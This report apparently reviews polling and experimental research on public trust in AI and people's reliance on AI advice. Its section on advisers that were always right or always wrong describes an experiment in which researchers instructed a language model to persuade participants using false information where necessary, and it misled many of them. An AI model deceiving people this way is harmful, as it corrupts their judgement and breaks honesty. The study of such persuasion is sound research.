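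Headlines about trust in technology companies can easily be misread as being about trust in AI. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reported that Edelman's measure of trust in technology companies had fallen by three points worldwide going into 2026. Trust in AI, however, had risen over the previous two years in four of the five countries where Edelman measured it, and had changed little in the United States. A fall in trust, a rise in worry and a rise in expected harm can each occur without the others, and only the first shows that people have become less willing to depend on AI.

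It is too early to say whether the incidents involving AI agents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards have changed public opinion. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, so its results are a baseline and can't show a reaction. Gallup's readings are a year apart, so other events between them could also have lowered trust. SEON's October survey on AI agents came after the disclosures, but one survey can't show whether people were more comfortable with agents in the spring. Repeating Pew's question with a comparable sample would be a clearer test, particularly among young adults, whose worry was already rising before July.

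## Why surveys of trust in AI disagree

Three US polls taken within five months of one another gave different estimates of the share of adults who trust AI's information. NORC found that half did in November 2025, YouGov just under a third in December, and Quinnipiac University about a fifth in March 2026.

| | NORC | YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest answer | A lot: 5% | A lot: 5% | Almost all of the time: 3% |
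| Second answer | Some: 45% | Somewhat: 26% | Most of the time: 18% |
| Neutral answer | Not offered | 23% | Not offered |
| Next answer | Not much: 31% | Not much: 19% | Only some of the time: 49% |
| Least trusting answer | None at all: 19% | Not at all: 22% | Hardly ever: 27% |
| Top two answers combined | 50% | 31% | 21% |

The differences probably come from how the pollsters asked, rather than from a change in public opinion. Quinnipiac asked about trust in April 2025, seven months before NORC did, and again in March 2026, and got largely the same results both times.

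### What moved the totals

The wording of the middle answers probably matters most. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but has caught it making mistakes would probably choose "some" on NORC's list, which counts as trust, but might well choose "only some of the time" on Quinnipiac's, which counts as a lack of trust. If we instead count everyone except those who chose the least trusting answer, the three totals become 81%, 73% and 70%, and the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11.

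YouGov's neutral option also lowered its total. Among the people who took a side, 43% trusted AI at least somewhat. If YouGov had omitted the neutral option and about five in six of the people who chose it had answered "somewhat" instead, its total would have matched NORC's.

Some researchers leave out neutral options. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, left them out because earlier work by Krosnick and colleagues suggested that people pick the middle answer to avoid thinking about the question. But a middle answer can also be sincere. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Twice as many people in that survey thought AI had more risks than benefits (28%) as thought the opposite (14%), but the largest group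 (43%) thought the risks and benefits were equal.

The order of the questions may have lowered Quinnipiac's total. Its interviewers asked people how concerned they were about AI before asking about trust, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. People who have just told an interviewer they are concerned about AI may hesitate to say they can trust it most of the time.

Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov used an online form. This can change which answers are available. In Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire, telephone interviewers record "don't know" if someone volunteers it, but online respondents can only leave the question blank. Four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on trust, too few to explain the gap. People may also be more guarded with an interviewer than with a form. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample the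 same question by telephone and the other half online.

The largest gap is between the totals from NORC and Quinnipiac, and the type of sample can't explain it because both drew random samples. YouGov surveyed volunteers, and its total fell between the other two. Its respondents used AI about as often as NORC's did, with 35% using it at least weekly, compared with 37% of NORC's respondents who used it that often in their personal lives.

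The share choosing the most trusting answer varied by only two points between polls, partly because a figure of 5% has little room to fall and partly because "a lot" and "almost all of the time" are less open to interpretation than "some". The share choosing the least trusting answer varied by eight points, also far less than the combined totals did. Comparisons between polls are therefore more reliable at the two ends of the scale than in the middle.

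### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

When a pollster asks about "AI" without defining it, each respondent decides what the word covers. Dreksler and colleagues point out that researchers have asked about particular products, whole fields such as medicine, and AI in general. Questions about AI in general were the most common in the database of surveys they used.

Differences in wording may explain why surveys disagree about how many people use AI. In June 2025, 46% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that they interacted with AI at least about once a day. That August, 19% told NORC that they used AI daily in their personal lives and 22% that they did so at work. Even if no one did both, the total would be 41%. "Interact with" can include a film recommendation or a spam filter, while "use" suggests opening a chatbot.

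In 2025, Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but far more concerned than excited when Pew asked about AI in daily life. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article, tried to explain the difference by repeating a poll with 500 US adults and using AI to help interview them about their answers. It concluded that people had been judging different things. The study was small, but its explanation is plausible, since people can like a product and still worry about AI's wider effects.

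Defining AI for respondents may not change their answers much. In November 2021, Pew Research Center described AI to respondents as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, and 37% were more concerned than excited. In December 2022, without the description, the figure was 38%. It rose to 52% by the following summer with no change in wording. The first two surveys were a year apart, so a change in opinion could have hidden an effect of the definition. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which it made little difference whether researchers asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or both. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the result may no longer hold.

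A survey's definition of AI can also make respondents think of particular uses. Quinnipiac's interviewers described AI as technology for tasks "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". Respondents who had been thinking only of chatbots heard this shortly before rating AI's information, and might then have thought of automated decisions too.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that used several names for AI, including "robots/AIs", "AI systems" and "chatbots", and argues that this makes the results more robust. The results do depend less on any one word, but averaging answers about robots and chatbots may not show what people think of either.

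### Whom or what people are trusting

Even when people agree on what AI is, they may be trusting different things. Suppose someone sends a chatbot a photo of a rash. She may trust the answer to be right, the app to keep the photo private, the company not to sell it, or a regulator to step in if the company does. Any of these could come to mind when a pollster asks whether she trusts AI.

Polls with similar headlines measure different kinds of trust. NORC asked about trust in information, while Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) mainly measures whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing", which is closer to judging a company's character.

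A small change in what people are asked to rate may also affect the result. The day after NORC finished its survey, the public relations firm Proof Strategies began asking 1,501 American adults whether they trusted AI searches to provide reliable information. According to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, 37% said yes, whereas 50% of NORC's respondents had at least some trust. Only 31% of Proof Strategies' respondents trusted information from the US government, so the 37% figure may reflect how readily Americans trust any source as much as their view of AI.

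Researchers sometimes combine several kinds of trust in one score. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, had participants rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use. It then combined the three ratings into an index of trust. If the index is an average, someone who gives accuracy a 5, social effects a 1 and safety a 3 scores 3, the same as someone who is neutral on all three. Yet the first person might use AI every day and also vote for a party that promised to restrict it.

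### Questions about AI that people have not used

When YouGov asked Americans in December 2025 whether they trusted AI to make decisions and take actions, few had much experience of AI doing so. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 59% of adults had asked a chatbot a question in the past month, but only 4% had ridden in a self-driving car. Someone who has never used an AI agent has to imagine one, and may picture a program that orders printer ink or one that drains their bank account.

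Answers like these may show who would be willing to try an agent, but they are a weaker guide to what the same people will do after using one for a month and seeing what it gets right and wrong. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that a person's support for a use of AI doesn't directly show that they intend to use it themselves. In the 189 surveys they examined, 88% of questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, and 7% concerned behaviour.

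### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. This would inflate the level of trust measured by surveys that use statements such as "I trust AI tools to give me accurate information", which Verasight used in June 2026. It would not affect NORC's question in the same way, because NORC asked how much people trusted AI rather than whether they agreed with a statement.

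To reduce the effect of people agreeing with every statement, surveys often mix statements that express trust with statements that express distrust. Much of the effect then cancels out. The three statements in *From tools to thieves* were all favourable to AI, so the effect would not cancel out there.

Answering habits also complicate comparisons between countries. People in emerging economies report higher trust in AI, and a reluctance to criticise could account for some of the difference. Researchers could test this by describing the same imaginary system, with the same record of mistakes, to people in each country. If Nigerians rated it as more trustworthy than Finns did, the difference would have to come from the people or how they answer.

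### Who answers

Many studies of attitudes to AI rely on volunteers. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had details, 18% used probability samples and 39% recruited people in other ways but tried to make the sample representative. The other 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

Quotas and weights correct only for the characteristics the pollster includes. YouGov weighted its answers by age, race, gender, education and region. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, those weights would not remove the difference. There is no clear sign of this in YouGov's survey, since its respondents used AI about as often as NORC's and trusted it less.

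Online surveys also risk recording answers that no person gave. In an online experiment for *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) included two items that told participants which answer to choose, so that they could exclude anyone who chose a different one. This common safeguard catches people who click without reading, but it probably works less well against a language model, which can follow the instruction. The risk is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because people who have a chatbot fill in their questionnaires are probably keen users of AI, and the survey would record the chatbot's answers instead of theirs. It is uncertain how often this happens. Answers to telephone polls with live interviewers, such as Quinnipiac's, are much harder to automate.

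### How researchers test a trust scale

Psychologists rarely use one question to measure something as complicated as trust. They prefer a scale, a set of questions whose answers they combine into a score, and they test whether the score behaves as a measure of trust should. Dreksler and colleagues found that the measures in public opinion surveys about AI had generally undergone little such testing.

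The most widely used scale is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), they asked university students how closely various words related to trust, grouped the words statistically, and built the scale from the results, but did not validate it. People rate its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

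*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on AI. In each of its first two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about an AI system and rated the system. In one story, an assistant on a comparison website had previously helped the reader choose a phone plan. Some participants read that the plan had suited them. Others read that it had poor reception and too little data, and that they were stuck with it for six months.

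A valid scale should give the better assistant a higher score, and this one did, with an average of 5.0 compared with 3.4. When the researchers changed the assistant's honesty, the one that ranked plans by quality averaged 5.1, compared with 2.8 for the one that put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so. Results were similar for a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and an airline booking app.

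The researchers also found that people who rated one trust item highly tended to rate the others highly. The scale scored 0.94 on a standard measure of this consistency, which normally runs from 0 to 1. People who generally trusted machines tended to trust the system in the story more, though not always when it had performed badly. General trust in other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the system.

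Finally, the researchers tested whether trust predicted what people intended to do. Participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". For the phone assistant in the first study, age, education, gender, general tendency to trust and the version of the story together accounted for 42% of the variation in intentions. Adding the trust score raised this to 73%.

That is a strong result, but it concerns what people said they would do, and no one in the studies relied on a real system. Participants also rated their trust and their intentions minutes apart, after reading the same story. "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, so we should expect the answers to match closely. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act as they intend, and recommend testing the scale against actual behaviour.

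Because 12 questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, they also produced a three-question version covering confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. They tested it on the phone assistant in two further studies with about 180 people each. It distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. However, they chose these three questions partly because the answers had correlated strongly with intentions in the earlier studies, so the short version was partly designed to predict intentions well.

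The short version also drops the five items about distrust, which help guard against careless answering. Suppose someone marks 6 for every item without reading any of them. On the full scale, researchers reverse the answers to the distrust items, so those 6s become 2s and the average is 4.3, near the middle. On the short version the average is 6, which looks like high trust.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

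Losing the distrust items could matter for other reasons if distrust is more than a lack of trust. Jian and colleagues thought the two were the same. Scharowski and colleagues tested this by showing 1,485 Americans videos of AI systems that worked or failed. In one video, a chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000. In another, a car approached a crosswalk and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

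A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as one quality fitted the ratings poorly. A model that treated them as two fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was -0.70, which is strong but weaker than the -1 expected of perfect opposites. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

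McGrath and colleagues also found that the items formed two groups, but they reported a single score. They note that the two groups could be an effect of wording, since all the items in one group are negative. This is hard to rule out, even though Scharowski and colleagues found that positive feelings were more closely related to trust than to distrust, and negative feelings more closely to distrust. That result would be expected if trust and distrust were separate, but also if people respond differently to positive and negative words.

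Polls show that people can have mixed feelings about AI. In June 2026, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were equally excited and concerned. Three months earlier, Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 35% were excited and 80% were concerned, so at least 15% must have been both. If people can also trust and distrust AI at the same time, a scale from "a lot" to "not at all" can't record both, and those people may choose "some".

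People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a weak guide to how knowledge of AI affects trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. That gap may not reflect what people actually know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's self-rated knowledge of AI with their test scores and found a correlation of about 0.06, close to zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure is uncertain. The paper also describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which those who scored higher on some parts of a knowledge test, including the part on AI and society, trusted generative AI less.

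### How many people use AI and distrust it

In NORC's survey, 62% of adults used AI in their personal lives, and 50% had little or no trust in its information. Based on these totals alone, anywhere from 12% to 50% of adults could be using AI despite this distrust. The actual share depends on how much users trust AI, which NORC also reported. We calculated the last two columns of the table from NORC's rounded figures.

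| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust within the group | Trusts AI at least to some degree, as a share of all adults | Little or no trust, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 17% | 4% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 12% | 4% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% | 15% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 8% | 30% |

About two-thirds of users trust AI at least to some degree. Only about one in five adults uses AI while having little or no trust in it, and most of them use it occasionally. Three in five people with little or no trust in AI never use it in their personal lives. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from comparing users with the whole public, as if both figures described the same people.

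The result depends on counting "some trust" as trust. Only 5% of adults had "a lot" of trust, so even if all of them were users, more than nine in ten users would have had some reservations.

Quinnipiac's wording also produces a larger overlap between AI use and low trust. In its poll, 76% thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, while 27% had never used AI tools. Even if all the non-users were among the 76%, at least 49% of adults had used AI at some point and trusted it no more than some of the time. The share of adults who combine use with low trust is therefore either one in five or at least 49%, depending largely on what counts as low.

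By the same arithmetic, an unrepresentative panel could distort a poll. Suppose a panel had 10 percentage points fewer people who never use AI than NORC's sample, and 10 points more daily users. If trust within each group were the same as in NORC's sample, the share of people with some or a lot of trust would be six points higher.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

The table shows that people who use AI more often trust it more. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which may be true, but a single survey can't show it. People who already trusted AI may have started using it sooner, and people may also have come to trust it because it worked for them.

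A third possibility is that something else increases both use and trust. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 78% used AI in their personal lives and 61% had some or a lot of trust in it. Among those with a high school education or less, the figures were 50% and 41%. Graduates may have jobs in which AI is more useful, or find its mistakes easier to spot, and either could raise both.

Users can also appear more trusting than non-users because people who lose trust in AI stop using it. Imagine that 100 people try a chatbot, and 40 find it unreliable and stop. A later poll would find 60 satisfied users and 40 distrustful people who say they "never" use AI. Users would appear far more trusting, even though trying the chatbot had raised no one's trust and had lowered it for 40 people.

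Trust and use are also less closely linked than they appear in the table. Americans aged 30 to 44 were more likely than those aged 60 and over to use AI (65% against 50%) but less likely to trust it (42% against 50%). Greater use hasn't clearly led to greater trust over time, either. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in under a year, while trust barely changed. Early users may have come to trust AI more, while newer, more sceptical users offset the increase. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they began using AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group and compare it with one that had to wait.

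### What a better question would specify

A better question would specify the system, the task, the stakes and whether anyone checks the result. For example, a pollster could ask, "If the chatbot you use most often told you that your insurance covered a $2,000 repair, would you book the repair without checking the policy yourself?" Two people who answered yes would mean nearly the same thing, unlike two people who said they had "some trust" in AI.

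Researchers have begun to write scales for particular tasks. Kopka and colleagues (2025) developed one for AI health advice that measures both trust and distrust and has a four-item short form. But among the studies he reviewed, Verí found no validated test that covers everything involved in supervising an agent, including limiting its permissions, noticing when its plan has gone wrong and confirming that it did what it reported.

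People answering the insurance question still have to imagine what they would do. A pollster could then ask whether they had received an answer like that in the past month and, if so, whether they had checked it. That would separate those with experience from those who are guessing. Some people would misremember or falsely claim to have checked, but their responses would at least be about something that had happened.

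Specific questions take up more interview time and go out of date when products change. A general question that never changes is better for following opinion over the years, even if its meaning is vague. Dreksler and colleagues recommend combining the two, with a fixed set of questions asked at regular intervals and others that change with events. Pollsters could also measure directly how much wording matters by giving random halves of a sample different versions of the same question, for instance with and without a neutral answer.

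## What experiments show about trust and reliance

Experimenters can watch people accept or reject an AI's advice, which pollsters cannot do. People who report more trust in an AI adviser generally follow its advice more often, but in experiments people also follow advisers they rate poorly. How closely trust and reliance match seems to depend partly on whether people soon find out if the advice was right.

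### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Researchers compare the person's two answers to see whether the second moved towards the adviser's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

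weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants. An AI system suggests 30,000, and she changes her answer to 24,000. She has moved 4,000 of the 10,000 between her guess and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. If her first guess had been 30,000, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it.

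When people choose from a fixed set of answers, researchers measure reliance with the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the adviser's answer. Someone who disagrees with an AI system on 20 questions and switches to its answer on 10 has a switch rate of 50%.

Neither number shows whether she was right to move. The weight is 0.4 whatever the town's true population. If the town has 28,000 inhabitants, the advice halved her error, from 8,000 to 4,000. If it has 21,000, the advice tripled it, from 1,000 to 3,000.

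To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers need to know when the advice was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, look only at cases where a person first disagreed with the AI. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations the person switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones the person rejected. Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI system on 20 questions, and the system is right on 12 of them. Ana switches to the system's answer on 10 of those 12 and on none of the other 8. Ben switches on 4 of the 12 and on 6 of the other 8. Both switch half the time, but Ana's over-reliance is zero and Ben's is 75%.

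Researchers disagree about how to measure over-reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's wrong advice. If the person keeps that answer, the traditional method counts it as over-reliance. A method from 2023 leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used each method, so two studies of the same behaviour could report different amounts of over-reliance.

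### Aversion and appreciation

Early results seemed to show that people rely on algorithms too little. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, who called the effect algorithm aversion, people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

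In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore gave the opposite tendency a name, algorithm appreciation, in a paper subtitled "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment".

The two findings need not conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion grew after people watched an algorithm perform. People who have never seen a system fail can rely only on their expectations, which may be high. The form of the choice may also matter. Participants in the 2015 studies had to commit to one forecaster for all later forecasts, whereas someone who receives advice on a single question can accept it this time and reject it next time. Later researchers have mostly stopped treating aversion and appreciation as rival accounts of human nature. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* that the same person may show both in different situations.

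The 2015 studies are also an early test of paid delegation. Participants who chose the algorithm gave up the chance to judge its forecasts one at a time, and their earnings depended on how well it did. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which participants earned rewards for accuracy and could choose between their own forecasts and those of an expert-built algorithm. It concludes that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

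That conclusion resembles the survey finding that many people would let AI buy something for them if they could approve the purchase first. But making slight changes to a forecast offers little protection when it is badly wrong, so part of the appeal may be having a say. The comparison with AI agents is also loose, because a forecasting algorithm only produces a number, while a person who gives an agent access to her bank account has to consider what else it might do.

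### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad AI adviser. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing the data.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using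 false information if necessary. Participants in these conversations did not know this, although their own instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the last question it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how much its record affected participants' willingness to follow it. In some groups, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer on the last question.

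| Participants and adviser | Learned the right answers? | Average confidence in own first answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, language model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, language model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, language model | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 97 students, language model | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
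| 140 adults, language model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 123 adults, another participant | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The middle two rows come from a single experiment with 420 students, which is the clearest test because the researchers randomly chose who received feedback. Students who learned the right answers followed the previously reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two earlier experiments showed the same pattern with questions the students were unsure about.

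In that experiment, however, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. So 67% of the students who had seen the adviser be right four times gave up a correct answer, which is not a sign of good judgement. Feedback had taught them how reliable the adviser had been, but it also made them more likely to follow its next mistake.

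Students without feedback evidently found some of the adviser's false arguments unconvincing. In the second experiment, when they disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. By the last question, however, students with the always-wrong adviser were about as likely to follow it as students with the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that a person may be confident enough to keep her own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

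People who were confident in the right answer were somewhat harder to mislead. In the combined data from the four experiments, participants who were 50% sure of their answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. When participants were 90% sure, the model was about 17 percentage points less likely to succeed with a false answer. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

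### Accepting an argument or trusting its source

A person can adopt an adviser's answer because the explanation convinces her, without trusting the adviser any more than before. Jones and colleagues partly separated the effect of explanations from that of trust. In the experiment with 420 students, about half had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" (a large language model) recommending an answer, so they had only the adviser's word to go on.

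On the last question, 17% of these students adopted the recommended answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Feedback again made a difference. Students who got feedback followed one-line advice 25% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Most of the model's influence in conversation therefore seems to have come from what it wrote rather than from faith in AI. Treating all of this reliance as evidence of trust would overstate how much the students trusted the adviser.

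In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time across five conversations. These figures, too, include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with the adviser followed the language model 83% of the time and the human 50% of the time.

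These adults were choosing AI over fellow participants, not over human experts. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, which on 48% of questions was not the answer they had first given. Their typical message was about a quarter as long as the model's. They used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for the model, and often made up facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high.

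The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human. Nearly all of those who had talked to the language model guessed that it was AI, but about half of those who had talked to a person also thought their adviser was AI. On the last question, people who mistook a human for AI followed their adviser 51% of the time, compared with 47% for those who recognised a human. Believing an adviser was AI therefore had no detectable effect on whether people followed it.

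The experiment partly supports the older work on aversion, because mistakes reduced reliance on the language model more than on the human. On the last question, a record of being right only half the time lowered the share who followed the model from 90% to 55%. The human's share fell only from 51% to 45%, which could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people punish a machine's errors more severely. But the model's share also started higher, and people still followed it at least as often as they followed a human with the same record. Jones and colleagues think the human advisers may have gained little from being right because they could not explain their answers well.

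### What people thought of advisers they followed

At the end of each experiment, participants rated their adviser from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how often it had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. Jones and colleagues concluded that people often showed in their ratings that they had noticed how good or bad their adviser was, but did not act on it.

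In the first experiment, students followed the always-wrong adviser 61% of the time. When asked afterwards whether they would follow it in a real situation, they gave it an average rating of 2.5. The students who rejected its advice may have lowered that average, but even if every one of them had given it a 1, the rest would have averaged only about 3.5, still below the midpoint of the scale.

Students' ratings of advisers also didn't match their behaviour when they received no feedback. In the second experiment, they recognised that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes, with an average rating of 3.0 for how often it was wrong, compared with 4.0 for the always-wrong one, but they followed the two equally often. In the fourth experiment, people noticed that some human advisers had been wrong more often than others, but were not significantly less likely to follow the less accurate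 ones.

These results show that people can follow advice from a source they think poorly of, although 61% is too high an estimate of how often they do. Students in the first experiment were so unsure about the last question that the researchers expected about 40% of them to switch by chance. A student who is nearly guessing loses little by taking the adviser's answer. The rating question was also about a real situation, and someone might reasonably follow an adviser in an unpaid quiz but ignore the same adviser when choosing a mortgage.

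The timing of the ratings is another problem. Participants gave them after the last conversation, when those with feedback already knew whether the final piece of advice had been right. Some may have trusted the adviser when they followed its advice, then trusted it less after learning the advice was wrong. To test whether trust predicts reliance, researchers need to ask about trust before participants decide whether to follow the advice.

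### Does reported trust predict the next decision?

Srinivasan and Thomason did ask participants beforehand how much they trusted the AI. Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI assistant. For each, they gave a first answer, saw the assistant's recommendation and confidence level, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant to help with the task from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem.

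Sixty members of the public answered school science questions, half of them with an assistant that overstated its confidence, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms. The researchers simulated the assistant so they could control how often it was right. It was right 71% of the time, or 64% for the overconfident version. Everyone received a small payment plus 10 cents for each correct final answer.

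When people disagreed with the assistant, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had just reported high trust. The correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups (1 is a perfect correlation).

Higher trust led people to accept more of both the assistant's wrong answers and its right ones. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. Even doctors with low trust switched from their own diagnosis to its correct one about a third of the time, perhaps persuaded by their medical knowledge or the confidence figure beside the recommendation.

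The correlations make trust look like a better predictor of individual behaviour than it is. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust rating and compared the groups, which averages out most of the variation. Suppose people switch 30% of the time when they rate their trust at 3, 45% at 5 and 60% at 7. The correlation between ratings and switch rates would be perfect, but if you predicted that someone who rated their trust at 7 would switch, you would be wrong 40% of the time.

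Grouping also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. If some participants always trusted the assistant and accepted its advice, while others never did either, trust and acceptance would be strongly correlated even though nobody's trust had changed. So the results can't show how much a person's behavior would change if her trust rose.

In a later experiment, the researchers made some participants wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust was above 8. The wait reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information about the assistant. Showing people with high trust some reasons why the recommendation might be wrong also cut their over-reliance, by 10% to 23%. These experiments support Lee and See's argument that time pressure and other circumstances affect reliance alongside trust.

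Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from records of their interactions with the assistant. They tested several methods, and none could accurately identify when trust was high or low. Even when trust and behaviour are strongly related on average, a person's behaviour is evidently not enough to tell how much they trust a system. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace surveys with measures of revealed trust.

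### Choosing whom to ask

In most of these experiments, participants could only decide whether to accept the advice. Outside the laboratory, people first decide whom to ask, and trust may matter less for that choice.

Pal and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The researchers varied whether the explanations were correct and whether the labels showed the true source. The students also talked about how they looked for help with their own studies.

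Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, which they said tended to make up facts and was weak at mathematics. Yet they said they turned to AI more often. It was always available, and one student who called it terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." It was also private, whereas students worried about bothering teaching staff or looking incompetent in front of them.

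Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on whether a source seems competent, while reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to use. They interviewed only eight students from one field, so the study can't show how common this is, and they recorded what the students said about their habits without observing them. The interviews do offer a plausible explanation for why people use AI heavily but trust it little. A student who needs help at 2 a.m. is choosing between AI and no help, so her use of AI doesn't show that she prefers it to a teacher.

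People can also ask AI a question without accepting its answer. Another student admitted to using AI more than they probably should, but said they could check its answers privately. If students check most of the answers they get, they rely on AI heavily as a starting point but much less as an authority. An experiment could measure asking and accepting separately by letting people choose between a chatbot and a human expert, varying whether the expert would know who was asking, and recording whether people accepted the answer.

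### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The experiments suggest that reported trust predicts reasonably well which groups will follow AI advice more often, at least when people quickly learn whether the advice was right. It predicts what one person will do less well, and someone who reports low trust may still follow the advice. Survey answers about AI in general should predict even less, because the ratings in these studies were about a particular adviser and task.

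The evidence on what happens without feedback comes from a narrower group of people than the evidence that feedback works. Jones and colleagues withheld feedback only in their student experiments, whose participants all attended one American university and were about 21 on average. The older adults in the fourth experiment were all told the right answers. Studies of experts are also rare. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their experience.

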